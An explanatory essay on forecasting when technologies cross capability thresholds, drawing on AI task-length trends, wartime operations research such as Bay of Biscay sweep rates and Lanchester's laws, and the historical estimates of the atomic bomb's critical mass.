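# Forecasting Threshold Breakthroughs in Military Technology and Artificial Intelligence

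## What it means to forecast a capability threshold

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic at about four times the average speed of the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but, as Grace notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), their speed made no difference on this route until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping.

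Forecasting a capability threshold means estimating where the threshold lies and when a technology will reach it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces technology forecasting as a structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted to identify technologies that would matter militarily. Researchers now use much the same reasoning to estimate when AI systems will be able to do particular kinds of work.

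Every forecast of a capability threshold needs a number that tracks how good the technology is, such as speed, accuracy or explosive yield per kilogram. Forecasters call this number a figure of merit. Magee (2010), in *Towards quantification of the Role of Materials Innovation in overall Technological Development*, a lecture at MIT, uses the term more narrowly and prefers to judge overall progress by measures of performance relative to a cost, such as computing speed per dollar. He reports that these measures tend to grow exponentially over long periods, at rates from about 2% to more than 40% a year.

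A capability threshold is the level of the figure of merit at which a system can first usefully do a task. For the Atlantic flight, the figure of merit was range and the threshold was about 1,600 miles. A threshold breakthrough is the new capability that appears when gradual improvement passes that level.

A threshold breakthrough is different from a discontinuity, though people often confuse the two. A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of performance well beyond its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures the size of such jumps in years in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Suppose a quantity was growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the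 discontinuity is 95 years. A threshold breakthrough does not require a jump in the underlying technology. For example, the range and speed of aeroplanes could both improve gradually while the record for crossing the Atlantic improved suddenly.

### Where the suddenness comes from

Some thresholds lie in the physics or mathematics of the system. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, uses the example of nuclear fission. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces rises smoothly as the mass of uranium grows. If that number is 0.99, the reaction dies out, and after a thousand generations about one neutron remains for every 23,000 at the start. If it is 1.01, each original neutron has about 21,000 descendants by then. Nothing special happens to any single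 neutron as the number passes 1. With good enough theory and measurements, a forecaster can calculate this kind of threshold before anyone has built the device.

Other thresholds are reached only when a system meets several requirements at once. A self-driving car must be safe in every ordinary situation before the authorities let it drive alone, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that by then it may be far better than a human driver at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore jump when the cars come into use, even though their ability to notice bicycles improved gradually. The date depends on the slowest requirement, so faster progress on the others does not bring it forward. Each added requirement also lowers the chance of reaching the threshold by a given year. If a technology has an 80% chance of meeting each of three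 independent requirements by then, it has only a 51% chance of meeting all three.

AI Impacts doubts that this mechanism often produces large jumps, because people can usually combine a half-finished technology with human skill. For instance, drivers already let computers navigate for them, so self-driving cars will not bring a leap in navigation. AI Impacts concedes that the argument works only for skills that can be divided between a person and a machine. A computer's fast reactions, for example, do not make a human driver react faster.

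A threshold may also lie in what the user needs rather than in the technology itself. A boat that can go only nine-tenths of the way to the next island is useless for getting there. The Atlantic flight was a similar case, because the direct route had nowhere to land before 1,600 miles. AI Impacts gives an economic argument against the idea that such needs make a technology's value jump. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres a second, and existing guns managed 100, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach the higher speed. Bullet speed would jump, but the gun's price would rise too, so value for money would hardly change. This argument is mostly theoretical, as AI Impacts says, and nuclear weapons are its one supporting case. It still matters to forecasters, because people who know where a valuable threshold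 lies will spend heavily to reach it, and a trend from before that spending may give too late a date.

Finally, a change may look sudden only because of the choice of metric. AI Impacts excluded such metrics from its survey, and gives the example of the rate of seltzer deliveries from one grocery shop to one street, around the time a household there found out that the shop was the cheapest. Pass marks have a similar effect. If the pass mark is 50, a student whose marks rise gradually from 48 to 52 goes from failing to passing, and a chart of passes shows a jump. A forecaster can check for this by using a finer or broader measure and seeing whether the jump remains. This does not settle every case, because the pass mark is a real threshold for a student who needs the certificate to get a job.

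People disagree about where the important thresholds lie for AI in general. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that nobody knows, and bases much of its case on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains have a similar layout, and the human brain grew to three or four times the size by small steps, yet humans can do vastly more. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so nobody can say how close an AI system is to an equivalent point. AI Impacts draws much less from the same comparison. Evolution was not selecting for engineering or science, so a leap in those abilities is weak evidence about what happens when developers aim at them directly. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence. Forecasters of narrower tasks can avoid most of this dispute by defining the task first and then asking what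 level of capability it requires.

### Projecting the inputs

Extending a capability's own record cannot forecast when it will cross a threshold, because the record before the crossing is all zeros. There were no non-stop Atlantic flights in 1910 and none in 1918. A straight line through those points stays at zero, and an exponential curve cannot start there because doubling zero gives zero. For a related reason, AI Impacts treats first appearances separately from discontinuities, because the first unit after a flat past amounts to infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate.

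The method also fails with a broader measure, such as the record speed for crossing the Atlantic by any means of transport. People had been crossing for centuries, so that record was never zero, but ships held it until 1919, and extrapolating their speeds would not have predicted the aeroplane. The useful series was aeroplane range, which was rising from far below the distance needed to cross.

Forecasters project the inputs to a new capability, which are the quantities it depends on that already have a history. Grace argues that this could have worked for the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to reach another continent. Anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted a sudden drop in the time needed to deliver a weapon across an ocean, and roughly the rocket speed at which it would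 happen.

Forecasting a capability threshold by extrapolating a trend requires two conditions. First, the forces behind the trend must persist. The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder when they change substantially. Second, the quantity being extrapolated must be reliably linked to the capability. Ballistics provides that link for missiles, but in AI the link is often a judgment. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts by extending the trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and then guesses what length would amount to the full automation of coding. Plenty of good data on the trend can make such a forecast look more certain than it is.

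### The crossing date

The crossing date is the date on which the projected figure of merit reaches the threshold. If the figure doubles at a steady rate, its level after a time t is

level = current level × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Setting the level equal to the threshold and solving for t gives

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current level. If a system is at level 10, the threshold is 160 and the level doubles every six months, the system must improve sixteenfold. That takes four doublings (20, 40, 80, 160), so the system will cross the threshold in 24 months.

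Suppose the forecaster has set the threshold ten times too low and it is really 1,600. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the crossing comes about 20 months later, at 44 months. If the true threshold is only 16, the crossing is four months away. A tenfold error in the current level also shifts the date by about 20 months, and neither shift depends on how distant the threshold is. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI systems, makes this point about its own measurements. With a doubling time of about seven months, a tenfold error moves the arrival date by only around two years.

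This tolerance depends on fast growth. Magee puts annual improvement at 35% for information transport and 4% for batteries. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the forecast date by just under eight years at 35%, but by 59 years at 4%, which is too much for the forecast to be of much use.

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away, because the error recurs at every doubling. The date also shifts if the growth rate rises or falls. The table gives the number of months until the system at level 10 crosses each threshold.

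| Assumption about growth | Threshold 160 | Threshold 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 6 months | 24 | 44 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 16 | 29 |
| Every doubling takes 9 months | 36 | 66 |
| First doubling takes 6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | 21 | 32 |
| First doubling takes 6 months, each later one 10% more than the last | 28 | 61 |

The 10% speed-up has little effect over four doublings but a large one over many. The successive doubling times (6 months, 5.4, 4.86 and so on) add up to no more than 60 months, so the curve passes every finite level within five years. A forecaster who assumes this kind of growth will get an early date for almost any threshold, and a short run of data may not be enough to distinguish it from steady exponential growth.

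The trend could speed up or slow down. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions limits on chips, investment and energy, which could slow AI progress, and the use of AI in AI research, which could speed it up. Later doublings may also be easier than earlier ones. For some software work, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes this to a system's ability to notice and fix its own mistakes, which lets it keep going on a task of any length. The forecast also depends on the choice of data. When METR fitted its trend to data from 2024 and 2025 alone, the forecast date for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier, a bigger shift than a tenfold measurement error would cause.

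Random variation adds a further error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple extrapolations of cost on 53 technologies by putting themselves at past dates and forecasting forward. They divide the error of a forecast into the mistake in the growth rate, multiplied by the time ahead, and the sum of all the shocks that arrive on the way. In their basic model the expected squared error, relative to the variance of a single year's shocks, is

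(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses. The τ term comes from the shocks, and the τ² ÷ m term comes from misjudging the growth rate. The second term is larger when τ is greater than m. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is about four times one year's shock if the forecaster uses twenty yearly changes, and nearly eight times if the forecaster uses five.

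Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier progress, roughly in proportion to their speed. Faster improvement therefore does little to reduce the error that noise causes in the forecast date, although it does reduce the error from misplacing the threshold. They deal with the noise by forecasting probabilities. For solar modules, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above the 2013 price.

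### Crossing, recognition and adoption

People may learn of a threshold crossing long after it happens. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. According to American Heritage, by October 1905 they had a practical aeroplane that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour, but the press and public still did not know about it. The Henry Ford's *The Wrights* describes five years of relative seclusion that fed doubts until Wilbur's public flights near Le Mans ended them in 1908. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Orville's later remark that scarcely anyone believed in flight before seeing it.

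Anyone who had predicted practical flight by 1905 would have been right, but a reader checking the prediction against the newspapers in 1906 would have marked it wrong. A forecaster needs a trend and a threshold to predict when a capability will arrive, but outsiders need a demonstration they can examine, and prior agreement on what counts, to recognise that it has arrived. Whether practical flight dates from 1903 or 1905, for example, depends on how long a flight has to last to be useful.

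Forecasting a technology's performance is also different from forecasting its adoption. The National Research Council lists the two separately, and in many past cases better performance did not bring rapid or full use. Grace found that people kept using other methods of ginning cotton for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's gin. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. Forecasters have also underestimated adoption. According to the National Research Council, early forecasts for the personal computer and the mobile phone failed to foresee the market because nobody imagined how falling prices and growing networks of users would together raise their value.

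Performance and market share also tend to follow different curves. Market share often follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as the market fills. Magee looked at 45 measures of performance, found signs of a limit in only three, and saw no S-curve in those three. The crossing-date formula assumes that doubling continues, so applying it to market share gives dates that are too early once the market begins to fill.

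For AI, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates capability from deployment in its milestones. One is AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks, whether or not anyone has yet used it to do so. The growth of AI's actual impact, it adds, depends much more on bottlenecks and deployment decisions, and the capability trend contains no information about either.

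## Wartime operations research and the arithmetic of combat

During the Second World War, British and American scientists began to measure what military equipment achieved in operations, work that became known as operations research. An engineer can measure how far away a radar set detects a surfaced submarine, but the number of submarines a squadron finds with that set also depends on where the crews fly, how tired they are and when the submarines dive. In Britain, the physicist Patrick Blackett led groups at Anti-Aircraft Command, RAF Coastal Command and the Admiralty. In the United States, the physicist Philip Morse led a similar group for the Navy that included the chemist George Kimball. In *Methods of Operations Research*, Morse and Kimball (1951) define the field as a scientific method of giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions about the operations they control.

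One of their examples, which they admit is trivial, involves a threshold. Soldiers at a field mess station queued to wash their kits in two tubs and rinse them in two others. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so a researcher suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. The change raised the line's capacity by only half, but on most days the queue disappeared. A queue grows when people arrive faster than the line can handle them, and the extra capacity was usually enough to keep up with arrivals.

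### Measures of effectiveness

A measure of effectiveness is a number for how well an operation achieves its purpose, as distinct from how good its equipment is. The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Early in the war, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean to protect them from air attack. The guns seemed a waste when judged by aircraft shot down, which was only about 4% of those that attacked, but they protected the ships by spoiling the pilots' aim. *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a critique of defence analysis by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, repeats Morse and Kimball's figures for ship losses: 10% of the attacked ships with guns sank, compared with 25% of those without.

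The Admiralty's researchers asked which weapons did most harm to British cruisers. Bombs caused more than half of the casualties. The researchers also counted the months each cruiser spent out of service, treating a sunk cruiser as 36 months lost, the time needed to build another. By that measure, a torpedo hit was about three times as serious as a bomb hit, which made the case for better underwater protection much stronger.

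### Searching the Bay of Biscay

Nearly all German submarines in the Atlantic passed through the Bay of Biscay on their way out and back. From early 1942 the RAF had enough long-range aircraft to hunt them there. The number of sightings each month was a poor guide to how well the hunt was going, because it rose with the hours flown and with the number of U-boats present. Morse and Kimball describe a measure that allows for both:

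operational sweep rate = (sightings × area searched) ÷ (hours flown × U-boats in the area)

The sweep rate is the area, in square miles, that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour. The Bay covered 130,000 square miles. At a sweep rate of 300, with ten U-boats present, crews would make about one sighting for every 43 hours of flying.

The researchers could also calculate the expected rate. An aircraft whose crew can see a submarine ten miles away on either side sweeps a strip 20 miles wide, so at 150 knots it covers 3,000 square miles an hour. In the first half of 1942 the actual rate was about 300. U-boats mostly surfaced at night and most patrols flew by day, which could account for a factor of five. Morse and Kimball tentatively attributed the remaining factor of two to causes such as tired lookouts.

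That spring the RAF sent out a few squadrons with radar and searchlights to attack at night. The U-boats then stayed submerged more at night and surfaced more by day, so daytime crews also found more of them, and the sweep rate rose for all types of aircraft. Germany then fitted its submarines with receivers that picked up the British radar in time for the crew to dive. By late summer the rate had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level. At the start of 1943 the British began to switch to a shorter wavelength that the receivers could not detect, and by midsummer the rate had returned to its level of a year before. In the autumn the U-boats got new receivers, and the rate fell sharply again.

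In two years, the same kind of aircraft, searching the same water, twice gained and then lost most of its ability to find submarines. No one could have predicted either loss from the radar's range. The aircraft's success depended on whether the submarine's crew had warning, and a cheap receiver could change that within months.

### Looking for factors of three

Morse and Kimball recommend what they call hemibel thinking. A bel is a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so half a bel is the square root of ten, or about three. They advise that a first study of an operation need only estimate each quantity to within a factor of three. If actual performance is within that factor of the theoretical best, refining the details is unlikely to help much. If the gap is larger, something is probably wrong and worth finding. American submarines looking for merchant ships in two Pacific patrol areas came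 close to their theoretical sweep rate of 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day, so their lookouts didn't need retraining, but the aircraft in the Bay fell short of their theoretical rate by a factor of ten.

The same rule helps in choosing between plans. Morse and Kimball used data from the second half of 1942 to estimate how many ships Britain saved per hundred flights of each kind.

| Use of the aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
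|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting every convoy all the time | 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | 1 |

The figure for the Bay shows how rough these estimates were. A hundred flights sank about half a U-boat. Each U-boat sunk saved six to eight ships, depending on the method of counting, and delays to other U-boats saved about one more. These estimates are too rough to show whether patrolling the Bay was better than escorting every convoy, so other considerations can decide between them. But the advantage of escorting threatened convoys is too large for any plausible error to remove.

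Past operations are a limited guide to large changes. Once a tactic works, everyone uses it, and the records then cover only small departures from it. Morse and Kimball warn that a completely different combination of actions may be too far from the data to extrapolate, and that assessing it may require a mathematical analysis of the whole operation.

Convoy records from 1941 and 1942 showed that a pack of U-boats sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so a ship in a large convoy was safer. With twice as many escorts, a pack sank roughly half as many merchant ships and lost twice as many U-boats, so the number of U-boats lost per ship sunk rose fourfold. Merging two convoys doubled the escort without adding warships. The Navy made convoys larger, and the gain was much greater than the researchers had predicted, because attacking in the North Atlantic stopped being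 worthwhile for Germany and the U-boats went elsewhere. The researchers' formula described a smooth improvement and did not include the threshold at which Germany would decide to leave.

### Lanchester's square law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester had found a similar squared effect during the First World War. Suppose R Red soldiers fight B Blue soldiers and everyone can shoot at anyone on the other side. Each Red soldier puts r Blue soldiers out of action per hour, and each Blue soldier puts out b Red soldiers. Then

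dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives b × B dB = r × R dR. Integrating from the starting numbers R₀ and B₀ gives

r(R₀² − R²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Red therefore wins a fight to the finish if rR₀² is greater than bB₀². A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. The number is squared because extra soldiers both do more damage and spread the enemy's fire over more targets.

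A small advantage goes a long way. The table assumes equally good soldiers and 1,000 on the Blue side.

| Red soldiers at the start | Red survivors once Blue has none left |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,010 | 142 |
| 1,100 | 458 |
| 1,200 | 663 |

With 990 soldiers against Blue's 1,000, Red would lose its whole army and 141 Blue soldiers would survive. Numbers matter more than better weapons: Red's soldiers would have to be 21% more effective to match the benefit of having 10% more of them. A general can also use manoeuvre to outnumber part of the enemy's army. If each side has 1,000 soldiers and Red's whole army catches 500 of Blue's alone, Red destroys them and has 866 left. Red then beats the other 500 and finishes with 707.

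All this depends on soldiers being able to concentrate their fire. If a battle is a series of duels, or if both sides fire blindly into an area, fighting strength is effectiveness times number, which is Lanchester's linear law. In his example, a machine-gunner is as effective as sixteen riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners under the square law, because the enemy can concentrate its fire on each of them, but only about 63 under the linear law.

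Both laws give average outcomes, which can be misleading for small fights. Morse and Kimball calculated that when five soldiers fight three of equal quality in one-to-one duels, the three win 23% of the time.

### Missile salvos

Lanchester's equations assume a steady exchange of fire. Modern warships fire guided missiles in discrete salvos, as Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, points out, and a single salvo can settle the matter. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed a model for this. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) gives its central idea in words, which amount to

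ships lost = (missiles arriving − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

If the defenders can stop every missile, they lose no ships. Suppose five ships can each stop four missiles, and two hits disable a ship.

| Missiles arriving | Missiles stopped | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 22 | 20 | 1 |
| 24 | 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 |

Doubling the salvo from 10 to 20 missiles achieves nothing, but adding another 10 disables the whole force. Suppose the attacker starts with five missiles and doubles the salvo every four years. The record would show no ships disabled for the first eight years, and a little over two years later the attacker could disable all five ships. A forecaster who tracked the number of missiles and knew how many the defenders could stop could have predicted when losses would become possible and when the whole force could be disabled.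 In reality the threshold is less sharp, because some missiles get through by chance even when the defence has capacity to spare. Armstrong's version of the model allows for this.

The example also shows where hemibel thinking goes wrong. Against 24 missiles, the five ships lose two if each can stop four missiles, none if each can stop five, and four or five if each can stop only three. A change of a quarter in the number each ship can stop is far below a factor of three, but near a threshold it decides the result. The rule of three is good for finding which quantities matter, but a forecaster who knows that a system is close to a threshold needs more precise figures.

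### What the records of battles show

The best-known test of Lanchester's square law is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima. The numbers of survivors he calculated from the law closely matched the actual numbers over the 36 days of the battle. GAO reports that many other studies contradict the result, and that Engel cautioned against treating it as proof of the theory. Fighter combat in the Pacific did not fit the square law. American pilots shot down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost, and Morse and Kimball found that this ratio hardly depended on how many aircraft took part, as one would expect if the combat were a series of duels.

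Hartley and Kruse (1989) ran a broader test in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*. They used data that the analyst Robert Helmbold had collected on two sets of land battles, one of 92 and one of 83, and on the Battle of Britain. For each battle they divided the drop in the square of one side's numbers by the drop in the square of the other's. If the square law holds, this quotient equals the ratio of the two sides' effectiveness and should not vary with the ratio of their numbers. On a logarithmic graph of the quotient against the ratio of numbers, the points should then lie around a line with a slope of 0. The linear law implies a slope of about 1. A third, "logarithmic" law, which in its simplest form makes a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, implies a slope of about 2.

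The slope was 1.5, which differed significantly from all three values. Suppose one side has twice as many soldiers, the sides are otherwise equal and losses are light. Under the square law, the larger side loses half as many soldiers as the smaller one. With a slope of 1.5, it loses about 1.4 times as many. That is still a smaller share of its force, so a numerical advantage helps, but much less than Lanchester's table of survivors suggests.

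Helmbold read the same data differently. He kept the square law and concluded that effectiveness varies with the ratio of forces. That could happen if, for example, commanders bring larger armies against stronger defences. Hartley and Kruse think such a link unlikely, but they concede that the data cannot settle the question, because the records give each side's strength only at the start and end of a battle, and deciding between the two readings would take figures from in between. Both sides accept that nobody can expect the simple square law, with fixed effectiveness, to fit, and this matters more to a planner than their disagreement.

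### The data behind the models

Planners used such equations anyway. In *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, Taylor (1980) describes applications ranging from platoon fights to theatre-wide war, and he calls their historical validation an important and elusive problem. In the same year, GAO examined four models that the Pentagon used to study a war in Europe and found that they differed in which law they applied. For ground-launched missiles fired at attacking aircraft, one model used the linear law and another used an approximation to the square law, and GAO admitted that it did not know which was right.

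The data were no better. One model took its casualty rates from 37 past engagements, of which 15 were on Okinawa, 11 in Korea and only two in France. The assumed rates of advance began as rough ranges that two American officers worked out in 1954 from 20 armoured advances and 32 infantry attacks, all of them successful. Around 1960 the Army War College expanded 30 of these ranges into 720 exact rates, largely by interpolation. A 1963 manual then converted hourly rates for battalions into daily rates for divisions. By the time of GAO's report, NATO countries were using rates that differed by factors of three to five, a hemibel or more, in studies of how long their forces could hold out.

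The Defense Department replied that senior decision-makers rarely see models directly. They see studies, and the director of each study judges how far to trust the model. The department added that a well-run study can help even when the problem is poorly defined. GAO agreed that such studies can help, but complained that analysts often didn't document their assumptions, so nobody higher up could tell which parts of a result were evidence and which were judgment.

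Hughes offers a more specific defence in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat used to evaluate their staying power* (1995). He accepts that nobody can know in advance how and where warships will fight, and he uses the model to compare fleets of equal cost by the share of its force each side would lose, rather than to predict a battle. Wills (2022) writes that the salvo equations have become a standard way of understanding missile combat, and that Hughes also meant them to influence ship design.

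This defence holds when the better choice stays the same under every plausible assumption. GAO's example of 20 NATO tanks against 60 Warsaw Pact tanks shows when it fails. To break even, each NATO tank must be three times as effective as an enemy tank under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. NATO therefore loses under both laws if its tanks are twice as effective, and wins under both if they are ten times as effective. If they are five times as effective, NATO wins under the linear law but loses under the square law, and a planner who has run only one model will not see that the results differ.

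### What forecasters took from it

Post-war analysts, including those at RAND who studied long-range missiles, kept the method even where the equations were doubtful. They modelled the operation, looked for the quantity that most affected the result, and asked what value would change the decision. Morse and Kimball had wanted numbers to replace the opinions of experienced men, who tend to remember the exciting events and forget the rest. Later forecasters without such numbers tried to organise expert opinion instead, most famously with the Delphi method.

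The last step helped answer a wartime question about radar. American submarine captains seemed to see more aircraft when their air-warning radar was on, and they feared that Japanese aircraft were homing in on it. The radar detected aircraft at 1.4 times the range of a lookout, so a submarine using it should have detected about 1.4 times as many even if the radar attracted none. A ratio well above that would have been a reason to switch the radar off. The actual ratios were 1.4 in one area and 1.3 in another, and the analysis helped end opposition to the radar.

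Military thresholds are harder to date because the enemy can move them, as the U-boats did with their receivers. In the salvo example, an attacker who starts with five missiles and doubles the number every four years reaches the defence's limit of 20 missiles after eight years. If the defenders double that limit every eight years, the attacker does not catch up until year 16.

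## The atomic bomb: a threshold calculated from physics

The critical mass of a material is the smallest amount that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It depends on properties of the nucleus that are the same everywhere, so no country could change the critical mass of uranium, whereas a U-boat crew could undo a gain in British radar by fitting a receiver. Two physicists estimated uranium's critical mass in 1940, before anyone had isolated even a gram of the kind a bomb would need.

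### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed without causing fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions each fission causes. The table starts with 1,000 fissions.

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,100 |
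| 2 | 810 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 729 | 1,331 |
| 50 | 5 | 117,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 13.8 million |

With k at 0.9, the reaction dies out after a total of about 10,000 fissions, far too few for an explosion. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the necessary growth at more than twenty powers of ten, which takes about 480 generations if k is 1.1.

The value of k is the number of neutrons released per fission multiplied by the share of them that cause another fission. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, k is 0.9 when 36% of them split another nucleus and 1.1 when 44% do. That share depends on the size of the lump of uranium, because neutrons start throughout its volume but escape through its surface. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. So k rises with the mass of uranium,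 and the critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1.

### From Szilard's idea to the first estimate

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, but he knew of no element that would sustain one, so he could not calculate a threshold, let alone a date. He patented the idea secretly in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, according to *New report* (2015) from MIRI, an AI safety research institute.

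In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons break up uranium. The forecaster Robert Prehoda later used their discovery as a model for spotting breakthroughs early. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Ord recounts that once the news was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. In April 1939, Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

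The first estimates of the critical mass were discouraging. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, put it at 44 tons. That autumn Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass but put no numbers into it, because physicists had only rough values for the quantities in it. Then, in about February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235. This isotope makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, but Niels Bohr had predicted that it splits most readily. With rough guesses for the uncertain quantities, the formula gave a critical mass of 600 grams.

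The following month, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) told the British government that a bomb could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating the uranium would take several months in the best case and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive", though they admitted they knew too little about large chemical plants to estimate it. They named the critical size as their only uncertainty.

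Frisch and Peierls were right to doubt their estimate. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was about 77 times too low, an error of nearly four hemibels. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to a conjecture that fast neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than they do. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, a critical radius only about four times too small gives a mass 77 times too small.

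Yet the memorandum changed British policy. The government had to decide whether a bomb was worth investigating, and either 600 grams or 46 kilograms would have supported doing so, because an aircraft could carry either amount but not 44 tons. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), also by Reed, judges the analysis fundamentally sound despite the error. The low figure may have helped persuade officials to consider the memorandum, since a correct one would have implied 77 times as much separation work. But later committees raised the estimate greatly and still recommended going ahead.

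### Making the material

The memorandum led to a committee of physicists, codenamed MAUD, which reported in July 1941. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable. It also pointed out that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, because a lump below the critical mass doesn't explode at all.

The report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, just after a disappointing American study. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British report with turning the American effort around, partly because it contained a plan for producing a bomb. Bush asked for a check on the British figures, and in November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would require 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The Academy did not think the exact mass mattered much, since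 a larger bomb would also do more damage.

The table compares the two forecasts with what happened. The outcomes for material and cost are from Ord.

| | MAUD Committee, July 1941 | National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 for a bomb | 11 kg | 2 to 100 kg | 50 to 60 kg in the Hiroshima bomb, more than it strictly needed |
| Cost of separation plant | $20 million | $50 million to $100 million | At least $870 million |
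| Date | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | Bombs in three or four years, with all possible effort | First test on 16 July 1945 |

Both committees misjudged the cost by much more than the physics. The two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so separating them took enormous plants. Oak Ridge, where most of that work took place, accounted for 60% of the project's spending, while all the scientific research accounted for 8%.

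The time needed to build these plants largely determined when the bomb was ready. The MAUD Committee planned to produce a kilogram of uranium-235 a day, and at that rate the material for a 46-kilogram bomb would take only five weeks longer to produce than the material for an 11-kilogram one. By the end of the war the American plants were producing enough for one bomb every two months, or close to a kilogram a day, at more than 40 times the planned cost.

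The MAUD Committee's date looks about a year and a half too early, but the committee had warned that any delay in starting would postpone the bomb by the same amount. The head of the American uranium committee had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and Ord dates major American commitment only from September 1942. Counting the committee's two and a half years from then gives early 1945, a few months before the bombs were ready. This count slightly favours the committee, because some research had continued before September 1942. The Academy's estimate of three or four years proved correct, but only because the government spent far more than the Academy had thought necessary. The programme spent $15 million in its first three years of official support and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

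The first bomb to explode used plutonium rather than uranium-235. Nobody had isolated plutonium when Frisch and Peierls wrote, and the MAUD Committee had dismissed that route. The Americans pursued both materials at once, along with several methods of separating uranium. The threshold calculation showed that a bomb was possible, but not which factory would produce the material first.

Once the plants were running, it became much easier to predict when the bombs would be ready. Months before the test, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, forecast in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that there would be enough material for a plutonium test in early July 1945 and that the first uranium bomb would be ready around 1 August. The plutonium test took place on 16 July, and the United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The uranium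 bomb had not had a full-scale test, which Groves considered unnecessary.

### Why good physicists doubted it

Fermi at first called a chain reaction a remote possibility. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Fermi's doubt was about the physics, and measurements could settle it fairly quickly.

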